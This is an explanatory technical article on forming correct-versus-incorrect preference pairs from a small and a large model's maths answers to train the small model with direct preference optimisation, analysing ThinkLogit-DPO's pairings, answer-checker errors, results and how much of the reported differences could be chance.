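# Building preference pairs from a weak and a strong model's answers to train the weak model with direct preference optimisation

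## Preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same problem, one chosen and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to use human judgements of which answer is better. In mathematics, an answer key can replace the human judge. A program compares each final answer with the key, and any correct answer can then be the chosen answer in a pair with any incorrect answer to the same problem.

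The two answers in a pair can come from different models. A small language model and a large one can both attempt a problem, and a correct answer from one can be paired with an incorrect answer from the other. Only the small model is then trained on these pairs. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, built such pairs for their method ThinkLogit-DPO, in which the trained small model guides the large one as it writes. Here "weak" and "strong" refer to the models' size rather than their accuracy. On the competition problems used for training, the weak model, which had already learned to reason at length, was right about 65% of the time, compared with 43% for the strong model.

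### Sampling and checking answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from its probabilities. Two runs on the same problem therefore differ, and on a problem of middling difficulty some runs reach the right answer and some do not. The text of each run, including the reasoning, is called a completion. Zhang and colleagues drew five completions per problem from each of their two models. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, an earlier application of DPO to checked reasoning, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) drew thirty per problem from a single model. A problem gives no pair if its completions are all correct or all incorrect.

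The checking program checks only the final answer at the end of a completion, comparing it with the answer key. This goes wrong in two ways.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong final answer (precision is at least 0.99) but recognise only 86% to 93% of correct ones. A checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example in which the only difference is a plus sign in front of an infinity symbol. In one audit cited in the survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. When this error occurs in a preference pair, a correct completion is labelled as rejected and training lowers its probability. If one of the two models habitually formats its answers in a way the checker mishandles, the errors will fall mostly on that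 model.

The checker also accepts right answers that come from wrong reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The final answer was right in 80.1% of cases and the reasoning was sound in 39.7%, so about half of the correct answers came from unsound reasoning. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, 13 of 31 answers were right, and none of the 13 had a sound derivation.

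Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning into six kinds. In a numerical coincidence, a bad method gives the right number, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. A solution may also test a few cases and declare a general rule, assume without proof that a triangle is equilateral, or divide by a quantity without checking that it is not zero. Some errors don't affect the answer, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value. In a "miracle step", the correct expression appears after muddled reasoning that does not lead to it. Mang and colleagues suspect that in these cases the model has often memorised the answer. When forced to answer such problems without written reasoning, the model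 had the right answer among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time.

How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning depends heavily on the problems and on how strict the reader is. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from the ones before, and many of their problems were of olympiad standard. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let annotators overlook small slips that did not affect the answer, and found that the rate of flawed solutions rises with difficulty. Half is therefore probably too high for ordinary school-competition problems. Small models still seem prone to the fault, though. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) judged the reasoning of three models with seven or eight billion parameters to be flawed in 50% to 69% of their correct answers, on tasks that included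 grade-school arithmetic. The rate also differs between models. On 32 problems that Mang and colleagues chose because the problems provoke the fault, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 12 of 25 for the smaller o4-mini.

A response counts as correct in a preference pair if its final answer is right, but the training acts on every token of the reasoning. This difference seems to matter. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on final answers alone was enough to get final answers right, but that they needed feedback on the steps, or a learned reward that imitated it, to get the steps right as well.

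### From a reward to a loss

The simplest thing to do with checked completions is to keep the correct ones and train the model to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for a completion and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole completion. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)].$$

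Incorrect completions play no part in it. DPO uses them, and its loss comes out of a different starting point. Suppose that a reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good a completion is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over completions drawn from $\pi$, and it grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

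This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, derives line by line. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation of the average of $\log \pi - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})$. The quantity $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ does not sum to one over all completions, but dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it a probability distribution. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best model is

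$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it runs over every possible completion. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term, with the model under training in place of $\pi^*$, is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. It measures how much more probable a completion has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale and times $\beta$. The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which the chosen completion $y_c$ beats the rejected one $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both completions answer the same problem, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Making the observed preferences as likely as possible then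 gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Computing it takes four numbers, the log-probability of each completion under the model and under the reference. Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling.

One step in this derivation fits answer checking badly. Bradley–Terry describes noisy judges, who sometimes prefer the worse answer, whereas a checker always puts correct above incorrect. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out what the loss does without the assumption. If chosen completions come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_r$, the loss is lowest at

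$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training raises the probability of anything more common in chosen completions than in rejected ones, whether sound algebra or a turn of phrase. The exponent $1/\beta$ is large in practice. With $\beta = 0.1$, if a completion is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, the optimum multiplies its probability by $2^{10}$, about a thousand, before normalisation. A short training run will not get near that optimum, but it moves in that direction.

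### What the gradient does to a pair

Write $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the probabilities that the model under training gives to the chosen and the rejected completion. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_c-\nabla_\theta\log p_r\big)\big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big).$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen completion up and that of the rejected one down, with the same weight $w$ on each. The weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so such correctly ranked pairs contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

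For example, the reference model might assign a log-probability of −120 to the chosen completion and −150 to the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$. After some training, the model being trained assigns them −118 and −153. These changes of +2 and −3, multiplied by $\beta$, give implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3. The margin is therefore 0.5, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$, and the weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$. The table compares this with other states the same pair might be in.

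| State of the model | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −120 | −150 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| After some training | −118 | −153 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Both completions less probable | −122 | −157 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Moved the wrong way | −123 | −148 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| Ranked correctly by far | −110 | −180 | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

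Before training, the chosen completion is already $e^{30}$ times as probable as the rejected one under the model. The margin is still zero, because the implicit reward measures only change from the reference. Every pair therefore starts with a weight of one half, however easy it is, and its weight falls only as the margin grows during training.

The third row shows a known weakness. Both completions have become less probable, yet the loss is the same as in the row above, because it depends only on the margin. Lambert points out that this happens in real runs, with the margin widening while the chosen completion becomes less probable.

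Long completions reach large margins quickly. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) writes the implicit reward as a sum over tokens, each contributing $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability. If the tokens of a 4,000-token solution each gain 0.01 on average, the total gain is 40, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward is 4.0. If the rejected completion is unchanged, the pair already matches the last row, although the change at any one token is too small to notice.

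SFT has the opposite weakness. It raises the probability of correct completions without pushing down incorrect ones. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat on correct solutions to grade-school word problems, incorrect solutions became more probable too, by almost as much. Plain DPO still did worse than SFT on the correct solutions, with 61.8% accuracy against 65.2%, and the chosen solutions became less probable during training. Adding an SFT term for the chosen solutions to the DPO loss brought accuracy to 73.1%. These results come from one older model and one dataset, but they are a reason not to assume that including rejected answers is enough to improve training.

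### On-policy and off-policy completions

A completion is on-policy if it comes from the model under training, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as another model or a human author. A mixed pair has one of each. Some papers define on-policy differently. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for completions from the model's current parameters, so a set collected once, before training, begins to go out of date with the first update. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it a non-negligible probability, whoever wrote it. By that definition, some of a strong model's solutions would be on-policy for the weak model.

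The choice between on-policy and off-policy pairs affects results, but neither is consistently better. Sun and colleagues trained two chat models on each kind of data and measured how often a judge preferred their answers. Llama-3 gained 9.5 percentage points from on-policy pairs and 3.1 from off-policy pairs, while Zephyr gained 5.6 from on-policy pairs and 12.7 from off-policy pairs. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, a model gained at most 1.7 points from another model's text, and often nothing, which was much less than it gained from its own text.

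### Why train the small model

Training the large model directly, where possible, works better than guiding it with a small one. On the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the 32-billion-parameter strong model used by Zhang and colleagues solved 14.6% of problems without guidance and 22.1% with it. A fully trained version of the same model solved 45.8%, but it had learned from 800,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues estimate that full training at this size takes eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They used four 48 GB GPUs to train 78 million parameters attached to a weak model of 1.5 billion. One trained weak model can also guide several strong ones. However, two small models must run alongside the large one whenever it generates text, which cut its speed by a quarter in their prototype.

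In other cases, training the large model is impossible because its owner does not release the weights. This kind of guidance requires only the large model's scores for possible next tokens. Zhang and colleagues also mention privacy, since a small model on a user's device could learn from private data and steer a central model that never receives that data.

Researchers are also interested in whether a weaker model can improve a stronger one at all. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* belongs to a line of work that trains strong models on text from weaker ones, and it identifies noise and bias in that text as the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues do not train the strong model. They train the weak model for a narrower task, which is to correct the strong model's errors without disturbing its correct answers. To do this, they include the strong model's own answers, good and bad, in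 the training pairs.

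## The four ways to pair correct and incorrect answers from two models

Both models answer each problem several times, and a program checks the answers, sorting each model's completions into a correct pool and an incorrect pool. The chosen completion can come from either model's correct pool and the rejected one from either model's incorrect pool, which gives four pairings.

| Pairing | Chosen completion | Rejected completion |
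|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Strong model, correct | Weak model, incorrect |
| Type-2 | Weak model, correct | Strong model, incorrect |
| Weak single-source | Weak model, correct | Weak model, incorrect |
| Strong single-source | Strong model, correct | Strong model, incorrect |

Zhang and colleagues coined the names Type-1 and Type-2. Other combinations are possible, such as one correct completion over another, or an incorrect completion over a correct one. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of correct and incorrect, using completions from a single model. Correct over incorrect did best on mathematics, though by a smaller margin than one might expect.

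### What each pairing does to the weak model

The pairings differ in how much of the text is the weak model's own.

In a weak single-source pair, the weak model wrote both completions, so training shifts probability between kinds of answer it already gives. If the model solves a problem by a sound method in three attempts out of five, it can learn to use that method more often, but the pair contains only methods it already uses.

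In a Type-1 pair, the strong model wrote the chosen solution, so the weak model might never have produced it. Training raises the probability of that solution and lowers the probability of a mistake that the weak model made.

In a Type-2 pair, the weak model's correct solution is chosen over the strong model's incorrect one. The weak model would rarely write that incorrect solution word for word on its own, so training it to make the solution less probable may do little to improve its own answers. This training matters more when the weak model guides the strong one, because the strong model is likely to start making its usual mistakes and the weak model's next-token scores can steer it away from them.

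In strong single-source pairs, the strong model writes both answers, and the weak model learns what separates the strong model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 53,000 such pairs from DeepSeek-R1. They first fine-tuned it on 78,000 of DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions, partly to accustom it to that model's style and format. Without such a step, both answers in every pair would be unfamiliar to the weak model.

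### Which problems supply pairs

The pairings a problem can supply depend on which of its four pools are empty. The table shows which pairings are available when each model gets all, some or none of its sampled completions right.

| | Strong model: all right | Strong model: some right | Strong model: none right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak model: all right** | No pairs | Type-2, strong single-source | Type-2 |
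| **Weak model: some right** | Type-1, weak single-source | All four | Type-2, weak single-source |
| **Weak model: none right** | Type-1 | Type-1, strong single-source | No pairs |

A problem yields no preference pairs if both models always solve it or both always fail it. If one model always solves a problem and the other always fails it, every pair must combine a correct answer from the first with an incorrect answer from the second. The models differ most on these problems, and a training set built only from pairs whose answers both come from the same model leaves them all out.

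A model that answers a problem correctly in every sample may still get it wrong on other attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting five out of five.

Pang and colleagues, who used single-source pairs, added a human-written solution to the pool of correct answers so that they could still form pairs for problems the model never solved. As the model improved, it made too few mistakes, so in later rounds they sampled at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, hoping to get enough incorrect answers.

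Dropping problems that neither model solves may lose little useful training data. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) manually checked problems that their seven-billion-parameter model never solved. In over half of them, the answer key was wrong or in a form the checking program could not handle. Dropping such problems therefore removes many faulty keys along with the hard problems. A faulty key does more damage if a completion happens to match it, because the problem then supplies pairs in which the chosen answer is wrong.

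### How ThinkLogit-DPO builds its training data

ThinkLogit-DPO uses only the two mixed pairings. The strong model is Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning. The weak model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is 21 times smaller. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 800,000 long reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1.

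Zhang and colleagues took problems from levels 4 and 5 of the training set of MATH, a public collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5 in difficulty. They used a script to read each completion's boxed final answer. They formed every possible Type-1 and Type-2 pair from each problem's ten completions, then drew 10,000 of these pairs at random for training.

Type-1 pairs should teach the weak model to preserve the strong model's correct answers and avoid introducing new errors. Type-2 pairs should make it more confident when it corrects the strong model's reasoning. The weak model might interfere with correct reasoning if it were trained only on Type-2 pairs, or never intervene if it were trained only on Type-1 pairs.

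The training objective adds the two together. Write $\ell_\theta(y_c, y_r) = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$ for the DPO loss on one pair. Let $L^+$ and $L^-$ stand for a correct and an incorrect completion from the strong model, and $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the same from the weak model. If $\mathcal{D}_1$ is the set of Type-1 pairs and $\mathcal{D}_2$ the set of Type-2 pairs, the loss is

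$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_1}\big[\ell_\theta(L^+, S^-)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_2}\big[\ell_\theta(S^+, L^-)\big].$$

(The formula printed in the paper omits the minus sign inside $\ell_\theta$. Anyone who minimised it as printed would train the model to prefer the rejected completions.)

The mixing weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the model trains only on Type-1 pairs, and at 0 only on Type-2 pairs. Zhang and colleagues set it to $|\mathcal{D}_1|/(|\mathcal{D}_1|+|\mathcal{D}_2|)$, the share of Type-1 pairs. Each expectation is an average over its own set, so this choice gives every pair the same weight, as if the two sets were pooled. The share is about 0.22 because there are many more Type-2 pairs.

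### The smaller model was the more accurate one

Type-2 pairs are more common because the small model made fewer mistakes than the large one. Each model wrote 28,860 completions across 5,772 problems. The small model got 18,651 right, and the large one got 12,412 right.

The small model solved more level-5 test problems than the large model (47.5% compared with 44.7%), mainly because it had long-reasoning training. A version of the large model with the same kind of training solved 72.7%.

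The small model's lead is also much narrower on other problems, and on some it disappears.

| Problems | Weak model (1.5B) | Strong model (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH training problems, levels 4–5 | 65% | 43% |
| MATH test problems, levels 4–5 | 47.7% | 50.8% |
| MATH test problems, level 5 only | 47.5% | 44.7% |
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 2025 | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| American Mathematics Competitions, 2023 | 51.2% | 57.2% |
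| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 28.9% | 36.9% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2% | 48.3% |

The second row comes from one completion for each of 262 problems, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. The small model's drop from 65% to 47.7% is too large to be chance. The small model may already have trained on some of the MATH training problems, since they are public. In that case, some of the correct solutions on the chosen side of Type-2 pairs could be partly memorised rather than worked out.

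The length limit probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues cut completions off at 8,192 tokens and counted a solution as incorrect if it had not reached its final answer by then. Under that limit, the weak model solved 16.2% of the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Xu and colleagues tested the same model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and it solved 28.3%. Their test set-up differed in other ways, but some of the weak model's "incorrect" completions are probably just unfinished. A Type-1 pair that has one of these as its rejected answer contains no mathematical mistake to learn from.

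### One problem, from answers to pairs

Zhang and colleagues print both models' answers to a MATH test set problem about a cubic polynomial $P(x)$ with leading coefficient 1. Dividing $P(x)$ by $(x-1)(x-4)$ leaves a remainder $R(x)$, and dividing it by $(x-2)(x-3)$ leaves $2R(x)$. The task is to find $P(5)$, given that $P(0)=5$.

The two divisors are $x^2-5x+4$ and $x^2-5x+6$. If the quotients are $x+a$ and $x+b$, subtracting the second division from twice the first removes the remainder:

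$$P(x) = 2(x^2-5x+4)(x+a) - (x^2-5x+6)(x+b).$$

Since $x^2-5x$ is zero at both 0 and 5, $P(0)=8a-6b=5$ and $P(5)=8(5+a)-6(5+b)=10+5=15$.

The weak model arrived at a wrong polynomial, $x^3-7x^2+29x+5$. When it tested this polynomial, a value that should have been 56 came out as 58. After recalculating, it attributed the discrepancy to an arithmetic error, kept the polynomial and answered 100. The strong model worked through a numbered list of steps and answered 55. Both answers are wrong, so these two completions alone don't give a preference pair.

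Five completions from each model would probably include some correct ones. In the table, S4 and L3 are the two real answers, and the other eight are invented. Three of the weak model's completions and two of the strong model's are correct, which is close to the averages on the training problems.

| Weak model | Final answer | Strong model | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 15, correct | L1 | 15, correct |
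| S2 | 15, correct | L2 | 15, correct |
| S3 | 15, correct | L3 | 55, incorrect |
| S4 | 100, incorrect | L4 | 55, incorrect |
| S5 | none, cut off at the limit | L5 | 25, incorrect |

There are four Type-1 pairs, which rank L1 or L2 above S4 or S5, and nine Type-2 pairs, which rank S1, S2 or S3 above L3, L4 or L5. ThinkLogit-DPO would add these thirteen pairs to its pool. The same completions could also supply six weak single-source pairs and six strong single-source pairs, but ThinkLogit-DPO does not use those.

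Training on the Type-1 pair of L1 over S4 makes the strong model's brief solution more probable and the weak model's long one less probable. In S4, the weak model did well to test a polynomial but wrongly kept it after it failed the test. DPO makes both the test and the bad decision less probable. The Type-2 pair of S1 over L3 has the opposite effect on style, favouring the weak model's long, self-checking solution over the strong model's short list of steps. On the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions problems, the weak model wrote about 5,100 tokens per solution and the strong model 835.

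### When the strong model is also the more accurate one

In most other work that pairs two models' answers, the larger model is also the better one. Training on type-1 pairs is then a form of distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the output of a better one (the teacher).

*Light-R1* is an example, although its student had 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues used correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as the chosen answers and their own model's incorrect solutions as the rejected ones, and trained with a loss related to DPO's. They had earlier used pairs in which both solutions came from the model being trained. They report that chosen solutions from a much stronger model worked better on hard problems. This makes sense, since a model produces few correct solutions to problems it nearly always fails. *InfiAlign* (2025) builds its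 pairs in the same way for mathematics, science and programming, with verified solutions from strong reasoning models as the chosen answers.

*SODA* (2026), a distillation method, pairs a teacher's responses, as preferred, with the student's earlier responses, as rejected. According to the paper, rejecting the student's responses suppresses its own bad habits, which imitating the teacher leaves in place.

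*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the student's mistakes are less useful than they look, because a student already fine-tuned on the teacher's answers tends to fail by a small margin. The paper gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, so it fails only when every number is negative. This second program is nearly identical to the correct one, so when DPO raises the correct program's probability and lowers this one's, the two effects mostly cancel and the student learns little. Cai and colleagues got better results with incorrect answers from a third, smaller model.

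ThinkLogit-DPO's Type-1 pairs are unlikely to have this problem, because a short solution from one model and a long one from the other have little in common. However, much of the difference between them is unrelated to mathematics.

Type-2 pairs become scarce when the strong model is more accurate. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak model 50%, and that their successes are independent. Two completions, one drawn at random from each model, then form a Type-1 pair 45% of the time and a Type-2 pair 5% of the time.

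The few Type-2 pairs are also less reliable, because rule-based checkers reject roughly one correct answer in ten. If the strong model writes 100 completions and 90 are correct, such a checker rejects about 9 of those along with the 10 incorrect ones, so nearly half of the answers it labels incorrect are actually correct. For a model that is right half the time, the share is only about 9%.

The scarcity of Type-2 pairs matters most if the weak model will guide the strong one. A weak model that will work alone can gain a great deal from Type-1 pairs, because they contain solutions it could not write. A guide gains less from them, because the strong model can already produce those solutions. Type-2 pairs contain the strong model's mistakes, which the guide should correct. A more accurate strong model supplies fewer of these pairs, and a larger share of them have false labels.

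## Which pairings helped in experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained the weak model on several datasets and measured how well each resulting version guided the strong model on 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC23). The guided strong model answered each problem eight times, and the score, avg@8, is the percentage of those 320 answers that were correct.

Guidance adds a correction to the strong model's score for each possible next token. The correction is the weak model's score for that token minus the score from the small base model, which is the weak model before it learned to reason at length. Guidance works with the weak model as DeepSeek released it, so the natural baseline is guidance with no extra training.

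| Extra training of the weak model | AMC23 avg@8 | Correct out of 320 | AIME 2025 avg@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 199 | 19.2 |
| DPO, Type-1 and Type-2 pairs | 63.7 | 204 | 21.7 |
| DPO, weak single-source pairs | 58.8 | 188 | 21.2 |
| DPO, Type-2 pairs only | 57.2 | 183 | – |
| DPO, Type-1 pairs only | 51.9 | 166 | – |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's correct answers | 60.9 | 195 | – |
| SFT on the weak model's correct answers | 55.6 | 178 | 20.0 |
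| SFT on the strong model's correct answers | 44.7 | 143 | 13.3 |
| Strong model without guidance | 57.2 | 183 | 8.3 |

The counts are calculated from the percentages. The last column covers the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Most of its results come from the July 2025 version of the paper, which has no results for the other three training sets.

On AMC23, six of the seven trained versions of the weak model gave worse results as guides than the weak model with no extra training. Only the version trained on a mixture of both pair types did better, by five completions. Training on Type-2 pairs alone produced guidance that made no difference to the strong model's score. The strong model did worse than it did unguided when the weak model had been trained on Type-1 pairs alone or by SFT on the strong model's answers.

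Zhang and colleagues compare each version with the mixture and conclude that the pairs must include both types and come from both models. But most ways of training the guide made it worse than the baseline, and the best one gained only 1.5 points.

The AIME results also weaken the case for mixing. Pairs drawn only from the weak model's answers and mixed pairs differed by at most one correct completion out of 240. Both did slightly better than the baseline, as did SFT on the weak model's own answers, which had lowered the AMC23 score by 6.6 points.

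### The fine-tuning comparisons

SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers changed little. This is unsurprising because the weak model had already been trained on 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's examples, and a set the size of the DPO data would add only about one percent more.

SFT on the strong model's answers hurt performance the most. The weak model is useful as a guide because it reasons at length, and training it on short solutions seems to have made it do so less. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that solutions on AMC23 averaged 4,343 tokens with ordinary guidance and 2,872 after this training.

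The published text appears to attach this explanation to the wrong training set. It lists the strong model's answers as Option 1, the weak model's own as Option 2 and DeepSeek-R1's as Option 3, but then describes Option 3 as moving the weak model towards the strong model's short style and overwriting its long reasoning. Both that description and the scores fit Option 1. The same passage reports, without figures, that Options 1 and 2 made the weak model better at solving problems alone. If the order of the list changed during editing, that remark may concern the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and the weak model itself. Either way, the paper gives no good reason to think that SFT on a better model's long solutions destroys long reasoning.

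The fairest comparison of DPO with SFT is between the two versions trained only on the weak model's own text. DPO produced ten more correct completions than SFT on AMC23 and three more on AIME. These gaps suggest that including incorrect answers helps, but they are small.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the strong model directly on 10,000 correct solutions from the weak model. It scored 61.6 on AMC23 and 8.3 on AIME, and they conclude that copying long solutions does not help. However, its answers on AMC23 averaged 1,040 tokens, which is oddly short for a model trained on long solutions. s1.1-32B, a fully fine-tuned model of the same size, scored 70.0 after training on only 1,000 examples. Perhaps the training had little effect on the model, in which case the result is weak evidence about training the strong model.

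### How much of the difference could be chance

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error in test scores. Resampling error arises because a model answers the same problem differently from run to run, and averaging over more runs reduces it. The other error comes from the choice of problems. More runs on the original 40 problems would not show whether a different version of the guide would do better on another 40 of the same kind.

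For resampling error, Wang gives a rule that needs only the accuracy $p$. Suppose that the chance $u$ of solving a problem varies from problem to problem according to a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, in which most problems are either easy or nearly impossible. If two similar models each answer a problem once, the difference between their results has variance $2u(1-u)$, and the average of this over all problems is $p(1-p)$. With $N$ problems and $K$ completions per problem, the standard error of the difference between two scores is

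$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{NK}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{40\times 8}} \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 percentage points.

Direct measurements roughly agree. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 3.9 points across ten runs of the same weak model on AMC23. The difference between two eight-run averages would then have a standard deviation of $3.9 \times \sqrt{2/8}$, or about 2.0 points. The same calculation gives between 1.5 and 3 points for most of the other models tested. With the more cautious figure of 2.7, a gap has to exceed about 5.3 points before resampling becomes an unlikely explanation.

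The error from the choice of problems is harder to estimate, because the paper doesn't give results for each problem. In Wang's measurements on other tests, this error was typically less than half the resampling error of a single run on a set of 500 MATH problems, and about a sixth of it for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on programming tasks. The resampling error of a single run on AMC23 is about 7.7 points, so these fractions give 1.3 to 3.8 points. The true value is probably nearer the lower end, since all the guided systems share a strong model and their guides share a starting point. Taking the square root of the sum of the two squared errors gives a total of 3.0 to 4.7 points, and a threshold of about 6 to 9 points.

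| Version compared with the mixture | Mixture's lead on AMC23 | Exceeds resampling error? | Exceeds both errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.5 | No | No |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 2.8 | No | No |
| Weak single-source pairs | 4.9 | Not quite | No |
| Type-2 pairs only | 6.5 | Yes | Only on the lower estimate |
| SFT on the weak model's answers | 8.1 | Yes | Only on the lower estimate |
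| Type-1 pairs only | 11.8 | Yes | Yes |
| SFT on the strong model's answers | 19.0 | Yes | Yes |

Even these thresholds may be too low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that standard error formulas usually understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks, and 40 problems is very small. Cases near a threshold are best treated as undecided.

The best-supported finding is that two kinds of training made the guide worse. Training on Type-1 pairs alone lowered its score from the baseline of 62.2 by 10.3 points, and SFT on the strong model's answers lowered it by 17.5. Both methods trained the guide to give higher probability only to the strong model's short correct solutions. SFT also lowered the guide's AIME score by 5.9 points.

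The mixture's advantage over weak single-source pairs is much less certain. On AMC23 and AIME combined, it is 17 completions out of 560, about 1.6 times the standard error from resampling alone. The mixture's lead over guidance with no extra training is 11 out of 560, about one standard error.

Running AMC23 more times would not settle whether the mixture improves on the baseline. Even with unlimited completions, the error from the choice of problems would be at least 1.3 points by these estimates, nearly as large as the 1.5-point gap. For that gap to equal two standard errors, a test would need roughly 600 to 1,600 problems, with eight completions each.

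A third error comes from training, because two runs on the same pairs with different random seeds can produce guides of different quality. Sampling more answers from one trained guide cannot show this variation, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs.

Scores can vary widely between training runs that differ only in the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three such runs of one fine-tuning recipe. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the same paper. In the worst run, the model left out the required answer line 41% of the time. If the ThinkLogit-DPO guides varied as much, the threshold for comparing two trained versions would rise to about 14 or 15 points, and the mixture's only lead above it would be the one over SFT on the strong model's answers.

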